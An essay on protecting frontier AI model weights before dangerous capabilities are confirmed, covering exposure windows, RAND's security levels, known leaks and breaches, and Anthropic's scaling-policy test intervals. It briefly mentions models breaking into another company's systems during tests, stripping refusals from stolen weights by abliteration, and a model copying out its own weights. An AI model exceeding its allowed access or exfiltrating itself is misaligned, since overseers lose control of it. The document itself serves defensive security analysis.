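# Securing model weights before a model is known to cross a capability threshold

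## Why weights are exposed before anyone knows what a model can do

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and they hold almost everything the training run produced, so anyone with the file, suitable chips and fairly ordinary software can run the model. The companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. They have also published policies that tie a model's protection to its abilities. These policies set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to substantially help someone who wants to build a biological weapon.

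A model's weights exist weeks or months before anyone knows what the model can do, and stronger safeguards against theft take even longer to build. If a company starts building them only after tests show that the model is dangerous, the weights will be inadequately protected from the time they are created until the work is finished.

### What a thief gets

Customers of a closed model don't have access to the weights. They send prompts to the developer's servers, which run the model and return text. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic closed accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, which it could do because Claude runs on systems the company oversees.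 A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware, without the developer's filters, logs or account bans.

Refusals differ slightly because the developer trains them into the weights, so a thief steals them too. But whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away, or find and suppress the internal activity that produces them (a technique known as abliteration). Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models whose developers publish the weights deliberately, but a thief can modify a stolen model in the same ways.

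Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of developing it. The American research institute RAND points out in its report on securing weights that an attacker who takes them directly gets the result of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. Running a very large model still requires expensive hardware, which rules out some thieves, but it requires far less than training the model did. Moving the file is easier, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 35 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, which fits on a memory stick. The largest models are bigger, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but their developers mostly don't disclose the sizes.

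Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. A company can change a stolen password or revoke a stolen key, but stolen weights work without any further contact with the company. The thief takes only a copy, so the company may not notice, and a court that convicts the thief cannot recall copies already passed on. The date of a security upgrade therefore matters as much as its quality, because new controls do nothing about copies stolen before they took effect.

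### One model, from first checkpoint to release

Developers publish little about who can access their weights at each stage. The account below describes the general pattern, and any one company will differ from it in some way.

In pretraining, the long first stage, thousands of chips adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting enormous quantities of text. Chips often fail, so the training software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from which the run can resume. A late checkpoint is nearly the finished product. The weights sit in the training cluster's memory and on its storage system, where the engineers who run the job and the administrators who maintain the machines can access them. If the company rents the machines, some of the cloud provider's staff may have access too. These people mainly know the model's training loss, a running measure of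 how badly it predicts text, and some quick automatic scores. A falling loss shows that the model is improving at something, but it is not much of a guide to whether the model can help with a pathogen.

Further training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools. More teams join in and create their own versions of the model, each with its own checkpoints. Much of this work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards success. It requires machines dedicated to running the model and generating attempts. These machines need up-to-date weights, so copies spread to more places. The model's abilities can also change quickly at this stage, so a score from last month's checkpoint may not reflect what the current one can do.

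The model next goes through capability evaluations, which should settle whether it has reached a threshold, though better-organised developers also run some of these earlier. Most testers only send prompts and read answers, which doesn't require access to the weights. Someone who steals access to a model can misuse it only until that access is cut off, whereas someone who has the weights faces no such limit. But testing does require running the model, sometimes with its restraints deliberately loosened. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while it was still testing their hacking ability. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that one of them was an unreleased model more capable than anything OpenAI had on sale, and that OpenAI had lowered the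 guardrails for the test.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, can begin before the tests end. Staff want the best available model for writing code and running experiments. Few of them can read the weights, but the servers that answer their requests hold a copy and must now connect to much of the company's network. The company learns more about what the model can do at this stage, partly from the tests and partly because hundreds of people are using it for real work. Release spreads the weights further, to data centres in several places and sometimes to those of partner companies. The public then becomes the largest group of testers and regularly finds uses that the developer missed.

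### Why the knowledge comes late

Some of the delay is the time it takes to run evaluations. A multiple-choice test can finish in hours, but evaluations for serious harm often involve experts working on a problem with the model, or a comparison between people who have its help and people who don't. Testers need weeks to recruit the participants, run the sessions and grade the results.

Interpreting a poor score is a harder problem. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Elicitation is the work of getting the most out of a model through better prompts, better tools, more attempts and extra training on the task. It keeps improving after the test because people learn how to use a model by using it, so they can later get more out of the same weights than the testers did.

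A developer that wants to keep its ordinary level of security has to show that the model is far enough below the threshold to allow for weak elicitation and later progress, not just report that the model did not cross it. A model can easily fall between "has crossed" and "clearly has not", as Claude Opus 4 did when Anthropic applied stronger security to it in May 2025.

A thief with enough chips can continue training a stolen checkpoint and make it more capable. The French company Mistral did this legitimately with Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. VentureBeat reported that the resulting model approached OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, on at least one benchmark. The training took Mistral's entire cluster and considerable skill, so it doesn't show what a casual thief could do. But for a well-funded thief, a checkpoint that correctly tests below a capability threshold today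 may be only a few weeks of training away from crossing it. Sella Nevo, who researches weight security at RAND, told VentureBeat that his biggest concern was the abilities models would gain in the future, more than those they already had.

### Four dates and the exposure window

Four dates are enough to describe the timing of any such case:

- *A*, the day the capability first exists in a saved copy of the weights;
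- *B*, the day the developer learns of it, or can no longer rule it out;
- *C*, the day work on the higher level of security begins;
- *D*, the day the higher level is in operation, for every copy.

The exposure window runs from *A* to *D*. It splits into parts:

*D* − *A* = (*B* − *A*) + (*C* − *B*) + (*D* − *C*)

The first part is the delay in knowing. The last is the lead time, which for the upper steps of RAND's scale of security levels may run to years. The middle part is hesitation: arguments about what the result means, or about who pays. Under a perfectly prompt reactive rule the developer starts work on the day it gets the result, so *C* equals *B*, the middle part vanishes, and

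exposure window = delay in knowing + lead time.

If *D* comes before *A*, the window is simply zero.

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, and the dangerous capability appears in the weights on day 50. The developer tests the finished model until day 130. The security upgrade takes 180 days.

| | Reactive rule | Upgrade begun in advance |
|---|---|---|
| *A*: capability exists | day 50 | day 50 |
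| *B*: developer learns of it | day 130 | day 130 |
| *C*: upgrade starts | day 130 | 130 days before the run |
| *D*: upgrade complete | day 310 | day 50 |
| Exposure window | 260 days | 0 days |

The 260 days consist of 80 days of not knowing and 180 days of building. Faster testing can shorten only the first part. If the developer tests a checkpoint on day 60 and has the answer on day 70, the delay in knowing drops from 80 days to 20, but the window is still 200 days. Even with instant and perfect knowledge, it would be 180 days.

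To close the window completely, the developer has to start 180 days before day 50, which is 130 days before the run begins, when there is no model to test. Whenever the lead time is longer than the time between the start of training and the arrival of the capability, no test of that model can give the warning in time. The developer then has to rely on another signal, such as an earlier model's test results or a forecast based on the planned amount of computing, or secure the next model without waiting for a signal. The only other option is to postpone *A* by stopping the run before the capability arrives. Stopping on day 130 keeps the model from improving further, but the weights from day 90 are still on the disk.

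The formula understates the developer's risk in two ways. First, it treats a theft on day 45 as harmless because the capability appears on day 50, but a thief who can supply the missing five days of training would still get the capability. Against such a thief, *A* is earlier than any test of the developer's own checkpoints would indicate. Second, *D* depends on the worst-protected copy, so an upgrade that covers the main storage system but misses an old checkpoint on a research server is not complete.

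The window also measures how long the weights are exposed, not how likely they are to be stolen. If the chance of a successful theft were a constant *p* per day, the chance over *W* days would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*W*. At one in ten thousand per day (another invented number), that is about 2.6% over 260 days and 1.8% over 180. Nobody knows the real daily chance, and it surely isn't constant.

### What has actually got out

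There are few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights, according to Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The story distinguishes theft from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of somebody else's. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of distillation by Chinese firms. Distillation copies a model's behaviour, often imperfectly, and doesn't require a break-in.

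The two best-known leaks of weights involved no break-in either. In February 2023 Meta announced a family of models called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread too widely to be recalled. This leak came after Meta had announced the models and chosen to share the weights with many outsiders.

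Mistral's leak came closer to the case that matters here because the model had never been released to the public, although nobody thought it dangerous. On or about 28 January 2024 an anonymous user put a model named "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that early tests by enthusiasts put it level with or ahead of Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had shared with a few selected customers (Dataconomy (2024) quotes his statement). The watermark may have helped to trace the leak but did not prevent it. Mensch did not ask for the files to be removed, but left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider attribution.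 By then, according to VentureBeat, another user had already put up a version with the compression reversed.

The most likely recent theft of unfinished models took place at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs and customises models for other companies. Fireworks had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Fireworks said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The second began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later the intruders had moved from there to the development machines and were running their own workload on them, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data,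 billing info during October breaches* (2026). Inc. Russia's summary of the company's 9 November notice lists model weights among the compromised data. An incomplete model is presumably one that its owner had not yet released. Fireworks has not named the models, but much of its business is in open-weight models, so customised versions of public models seem more likely than anything near a capability threshold. The word "compromised" also doesn't prove that the intruders kept copies. Still, an ordinary training run leaves open the route they took, through a rented machine used for development.

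The most prominent criminal case involved trade secrets rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He copied the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. It described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. This could help someone build the machines that train a model, but the department's list of stolen secrets includes no weights. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the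 Chinese government but let the trade-secret counts stand, according to Reuters's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding was sentenced to a day short of twelve months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and is appealing. The case is relevant to timing because an insider with legitimate access kept copying confidential material for most of a year.

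Anthropic had two incidents involving unreleased models in the spring of 2026, though neither is reported to have involved weights. In March, a wrong default setting in its publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, some of which described an unannounced model (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*). In April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release. The users belonged to a Discord channel that hunts for information about unreleased models, according to Euronews (2026), citing Bloomberg. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group found the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company, Mercor. Anthropic said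 it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment. The group gained use of the model, which Anthropic could cut off, but they got it through the evaluation stage and went looking because the model was unreleased. That is a reason to doubt that the daily chance of theft stays constant while a developer finishes its tests.

No theft of weights from a leading laboratory has been confirmed, but it is hard to say how reassuring that is. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one has strong commercial reasons to stay quiet. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on all known attempts to get at their weights, and on their defences. None of the companies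 immediately responded to Reuters, Alper reported.

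## What stronger security takes, and what it costs to start early

How long a security upgrade takes depends on whom it has to keep out. A developer can stop most amateurs with the ordinary controls of a commercial cloud provider. Stopping a leading intelligence service takes isolated buildings, different chips and vetted staff, which a developer can't get in a few weeks. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, contains the five-step scale usually used to describe the difference.

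### Five levels, and the attackers they should stop

Sella Nevo and his co-authors at RAND began by listing 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. Four of the groups are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, defeating the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less protected copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI software, eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and bribing or threatening people.

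About thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry advised on how feasible each attack route would be for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose class of attacker could plausibly use the route it blocks. Each level also includes all the countermeasures from the levels below it.

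| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, a cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Few people with access, software interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
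| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, software and hardware only from in-house or extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

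With confidential computing, the processor protects data while working on it, so even the people who run the machine can't read it. SL4 is meant to protect the weights against the kind of operation that a state with top cyber capabilities can run more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 against the few operations that such a state cares about most.

SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop insiders, and most of its new measures limit what any one employee can do. Nevo explained why in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and a chief executive is 98% sure of each one that they won't leak them. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Nevo doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much confidence.

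Much of SL3 consists of rules, software and staff. For SL4, the experts did not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so the developer has to build protections into the hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. Eight of the 38 attack routes were infeasible for every attacker up to the criminal syndicates but feasible for states. A company that has done SL3 well may therefore have no plans for some of what SL4 requires. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet, and that implementing all its measures would probably require help from the national security community.

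The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a top state.

### How long the upper levels take

RAND's main chapters warn that some of the work may take years, but they don't give a number of months for any level. They advise a developer that has to climb several levels in a few years to start on the slow measures from the higher levels while it is still finishing the lower ones. RAND also allows for applying security by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet.

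Nevo later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if American national security came to depend tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to protect them. He proposed a two-to-three-year government-led programme and estimated that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from the leading developers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out a first draft limited to requirements with long lead times. They argue that reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029 requires starting now, because a developer can't retrofit these things when the need becomes urgent. Three examples show why:

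- *Buildings.* Rooms with network access to the weights must meet US government standards for handling secret intelligence, with unbroken walls, shielding against radio leakage and, in general, no windows. Builders should put the shielding in during construction wherever they can.
- *Chips.* The processors must protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host computer or has the hardware in his hands. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the host's central processor for part of the protection. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and a customer who stays out of the design phase can't add them afterwards.
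- *People.* Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and always in pairs. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

The Security Level 5 (SL5) task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. Both figures cover only activation, not the years of preparation before it.

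RAND has since softened its 2024 judgement for inference, which means running a finished model. Inference is much easier to isolate than training. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a developer or government can use proven technologies to build a data centre today that protects AI models from advanced state attackers. The design relies on strict partitioning and on data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. Such a centre can't protect a checkpoint during the training run that produces it. If built in advance, it could take in a model that turns out to be dangerous after training, an emergency for which Nevo had suggested small secure sites.

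Public estimates of how long it takes to reach SL4 alone are hard to find. SL4 already requires changes to hardware and data centres, so a year or more seems a reasonable guess for a company starting from SL3.

### Where developers stand

The best-known outside estimate of developers' security levels is informal. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that the most advanced might have started on some SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind. She said researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights, which would fail SL2. She based the estimate on her dealings with the companies because, as she pointed out, nobody had published the facts. In the same month as the talk, Anthropic activated its own standard for protecting against most non-state attackers.

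More recent outside views are not obviously better informed. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a series of blunders at Anthropic over three months in 2026 showed a low baseline of security. Outsiders have little other evidence, but mistakes in a publishing system are a poor guide to how a company stores its weights, which it may guard far more closely than its draft announcements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent experts with access to non-public information should verify developers' security claims. Without such checks, outsiders have to rely on the developer to say when an upgrade is complete.

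An auditor would also need a standard to audit against. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard specific to AI data centres and recommended writing one in phases, with protection against states in the later phases. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a first public draft of its own threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The draft offers only basic recommendations, so a developer that wants SL4 would now have to start building before any official standard specifies what to build.

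### When the upgrade arrives a generation late

Meanwhile, model performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, as estimated in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a newer British figure of a doubling at least every four months on benchmark tasks. Compounding those rates over different lead times gives the following growth.

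| Lead time | Doubling every eight months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (switching on a prepared SL5) | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3 years | 23 times | 512 times |

The bottom rows give only a sense of scale, because a doubled benchmark score does not mean doubled danger and a trend measured over a year or two may not last for three. The top row is more worrying in practice. At the faster rate, even a developer that had spent years preparing for SL5 would reach it with models nearly three times as capable on this measure as the one that raised concern.

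Suppose a developer finishes a new top model every six months and needs twelve months to move from SL2 to SL3 (both numbers are invented). In month 0, its tests show that model 1 needs SL3. Model 2 is complete in month 6, still under SL2. Model 3 is complete in month 12, just as SL3 takes effect, but its capabilities may require SL4, which would put the developer behind again even though it kept its promise about model 1. This happens whenever the security upgrade takes longer than the time between one model's test result and the next model's first dangerous checkpoint, which may come months before that model's release.

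Attackers also get better. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo expected AI to favour attackers over defenders in the near term, and thought that within a year models might break into a whole business network for unskilled users. RAND based its security levels on what each class of attacker could do in 2024. If criminals acquire abilities that only states had then, a company that completes the SL3 checklist in 2027 may have less protection than SL3 was meant to provide.

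### The argument for starting early

The first reason to secure weights early is that theft is irreversible. A stolen model may soon go out of date, and in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo accepted that this matters for economic competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. He thought it hardly mattered for misuse, since a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has a better one.

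The claim that lead times are long is very strong for SL5, fairly strong for SL4 and weaker for SL3. For SL3, a determined company with good basic systems might cut access, add approvals and harden its interfaces in months. But those basic systems also take time to build, and they were one of the few things RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on.

Tests are slow, and their results also depend on the method. Nevo reported in the 2026 interview that when RAND added agents (AI systems that can use tools and work through many steps) to its evaluations, it found many capabilities that earlier testing had missed. A developer that waited for the earlier tests to detect those capabilities would have begun its security upgrade even later, or not at all.

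If all of this is right, a developer that waits for a test result before strengthening security will leave dangerous weights exposed. The weights may not be stolen in that time, though, and closing the gap may not be worthwhile. There is some reason to expect attempts, since The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes models still under test as particularly valuable targets for China. That suggests a motive for theft, but it doesn't show how often attempts would succeed.

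### What can be said against it

Strong security slows researchers down, which is why they dislike it. RAND accepted that SL4 requires far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would require the largest sacrifices. Some wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues would stop anyone from writing and running code interactively on systems that touch the weights, and might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart had earlier warned that AI companies would lose too much productivity if they separated information as strictly as secret government programmes do.

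Nevo proposes creating "optionality", which means building the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them yet. This doesn't slow research, because nobody has to work under the new rules until the developer activates them. But activating them will slow research, and a company that dreads the slowdown will be tempted to decide that the evidence isn't strong enough yet. Better interfaces are a more lasting remedy. Most people who use a model's weights don't need to copy them, and tighter security hinders them less if the software lets them run their experiments without that ability.

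A second complaint is that a developer may pay to secure a model that turns out to be well below the threshold. That model didn't need the expense, but the next one might, and it can use the same buildings, procedures and staff. A developer can also spend in stages, paying first for the slow items and leaving the rest until a warning comes. Staging works better for SL3 and SL4 than for SL5, where the slow items are the expensive ones.

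Early controls may also turn out to guard against the wrong threat. A rival might not need the weights if it can learn how to train an equally good model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 ways to steal such know-how, and a spy can pick up some of it in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen. A physical limit on how fast data can leave a building would not prevent that. The model itself might also be a threat, if it tries to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues reply that defences against this overlap substantially with defences against states, although their first draft includes no measures specific to it.

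It is sensible to start with controls that help against many attackers, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access, and to commit to specialised controls later where the schedule allows. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues for securing current models to SL3 because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Developers can't wait for certainty about the threat before spending on chips and buildings, so some of that money will probably be wasted.

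The last worry is that if a company announces stronger security for one model after another and none proves dangerous, its staff and the public may stop believing its warnings. But a precaution taken at a 20% chance of danger should prove unnecessary four times out of five. The company can say so beforehand, describe the upgrade as a response to uncertainty, and publish what later tests find. It can also put upgrades on a fixed timetable, so that they don't depend on a warning. None of this helps if outsiders suspect that the warnings are advertising, which is another reason for independent checks.

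### A decision rule with invented numbers

These considerations fit into a simple comparison. Early security pays if

*P*(over threshold) × reduction in *P*(theft) × harm > cost.

*P*(over threshold) is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability. The reduction in *P*(theft) is how much the early upgrade lowers the chance of theft during the period it covers, and harm is the average damage if a thief gets a model that is over the threshold. Suppose the first is 0.2, the second is 0.02 (say, from 3% to 1%) and the upgrade costs $100 million. All three numbers are invented. Since 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, early security pays when the harm exceeds $100 million ÷ 0.004, or $25 billion. Changing one assumption at a time moves that figure a great deal:

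| Assumption (all invented) | Early security pays if harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $25 billion |
| The same upgrade protects four successive models | $6.25 billion |
| *P*(over threshold) is 0.05 | $100 billion |
| Reduction in *P*(theft) is 0.002 | $250 billion |
| Cost is $10 billion | $2.5 trillion |

Harm here is an average over everything thieves might do, including nothing. If the worst outcome would cost $1 trillion and a thief has a 1% chance of causing it, that outcome adds $10 billion to the average, which is not enough in the starting case. A 5% chance adds $50 billion, which is enough.

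A company making this calculation for itself will also get a different answer from a government. If the harm is $100 billion and the company would bear a tenth of it, the company counts only $10 billion and won't buy the upgrade, even though society would gain from it. Nevo gives this as one of two reasons why companies spend too little on security. The other is that a company that spends heavily alone falls behind its competitors. A former member of Anthropic's security team also spoke of an "incentive problem" in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

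Cost is the easiest of the four inputs to estimate, although lost research time is hard to price. Capability tests and the results of earlier models provide some evidence about *P*(over threshold). Harm is much harder to estimate because it depends on who steals the model and on events with no precedent. Reasonable estimates of it could differ by a factor of a hundred.

The reduction in theft may be the hardest of all to estimate, because so few thefts are known and victims can miss them. In the SolarWinds attack, which Nevo attributed to a Russian espionage group, the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to their targets. The experts' disagreement about the upper security levels adds to the uncertainty. Moving to SL5 would not reduce the chance of theft if SL3 already stops everybody, or protect against a top state if nothing can stop one. The largest investments are worthwhile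 only if the truth lies between those views, and there is little public evidence on where.

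## Anthropic's policy of 2023 to 2025: testing at intervals and pausing training

A developer can decide in advance how often to test and when to stop training, even if it can't put numbers on theft and harm. Anthropic (2023) did this in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

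Each level had two sets of safeguards: deployment measures, which covered use of the model, and containment measures, which covered the risks of merely possessing it. The containment measures were mostly security for the weights, and they had to be in place earlier. Anthropic promised to have the ASL-3 containment measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures we have implemented". A model counted as ASL-3 if it was dangerous at any stage of training, including before it had learned to refuse harmful requests, because a thief could remove the refusals. It also counted if further work costing less than 1% of the original training would make it dangerous. This covers a thief who improves a stolen checkpoint within that budget, but not one who spends more.

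### The 4x step and the 6x buffer

Anthropic scheduled its tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new technique gets the same result from half the computing, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute. Anthropic promised to test for the next level "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". It also promised to test every three months, to pick up improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

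Testing at intervals would not have been enough by itself, since a model could pass one test and be well over the threshold by the next. Anthropic therefore aimed for a safety buffer, with tests that would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold.

Let *T* be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. The alarm should then go off at *T*/6. In the worst case, a model passes a test at just under *T*/6. The next test comes at four times that effective compute, or about 0.67*T*, and raises the alarm. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before it reaches *T*. Anthropic counted on that margin to let training continue while the tests ran.

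How long the buffer lasts depends on how fast models grow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) roughly estimates that effective compute at the frontier grew 35x a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace the whole 6x buffer lasts about six months and the last factor of 1.5 about six weeks, although effective compute can grow much faster during a single training run. Anthropic guessed in 2023 that ASL-4 security would need several years of planning, far longer than the buffer would last. But the buffer only had to cover testing time, because Anthropic planned to stop training while it built whatever was missing. In terms of the four dates, the pause would postpone *A*, the day the capability first exists, until after *D*, the day the stronger security is in operation.

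If a test suggested that a model was close to the next level and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If a model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic would "immediately lock down access to the weights", and its chief executive and head of information security would help decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

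If the tests gave warning early enough, no dangerous checkpoint would exist under weak security, but Anthropic could not establish that the tests would do so.

### What the first year showed

Anthropic replaced version 1.0 on 15 October 2024 and published a review of its compliance with that version. In the fuller account, still on the company's policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted four shortfalls. The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month limit. Staff had replaced the example tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers) and best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts). In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish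 the 6x buffer.

The three days hardly matter, and Anthropic used them to improve the tests. Weak elicitation is more serious. If better prompting would have been worth a factor of two in effective compute (an invented figure), the 6x buffer is really only 3x. That is smaller than the 4x step between tests, so a model could pass one test and be over the threshold by the next.

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic judged that the shortfalls had posed minimal risk, partly because its evaluations still showed the models to be far enough from the thresholds. This argument relies on some of the tests whose elicitation was in doubt. An outside critique with nearly the same title, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, disputed the company's view that substantial under-elicitation was unlikely. It quoted Anthropic's own report on Claude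 3, in which the testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. But the critique agreed that better elicitation probably wouldn't have taken the most recently tested models over a threshold. Anthropic therefore probably didn't expose dangerous weights in that first year, but this was due more to its models' distance from the thresholds than to the buffer.

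### Why nobody could measure the buffer

To set an alarm at 6x less effective compute than a threshold, a developer has to know what a model at the threshold would score and how fast scores rise as compute approaches that level. It has no model at the threshold to test, so it must extrapolate from weaker ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts agree a score of 60% on some test marks the threshold, and that each 4x step has so far added 10 points. A factor of six then adds about 13 points, so the alarm should be set at 47%. If scores rise three times as fast near the threshold, a factor of six adds 39 points, and the alarm should be set at 21%. A developer that has only tested weak models can't tell which setting is right.

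In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set the alarm for its autonomy tests at passing half of the tasks, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts. Anthropic deliberately set this bar low to create a buffer below the real threshold, but the policy contains no calculation linking the bar to a factor of six. A reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's May 2024 progress report, could only guess whether the alarm scores were supposed to be 6x below the real thresholds.

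Anthropic conceded in its review that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered this safe while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

### Version 2: showing that a model is far enough away

Version 2.0 dropped the 6x figure and the three-month interval. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, kept the new timing rules and narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 Security Standard had to protect against. These rules lasted until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

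Under version 2.2, Anthropic began with a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to get a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its effective compute was at least 4x higher, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure them. If neither condition applied, no further testing was necessary, although the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could order it. Because the comparison was with the last model to get a comprehensive assessment, smaller increases added up. If two successive models each grew 3x, the total increase would be 9x, and the second model would need a comprehensive assessment.

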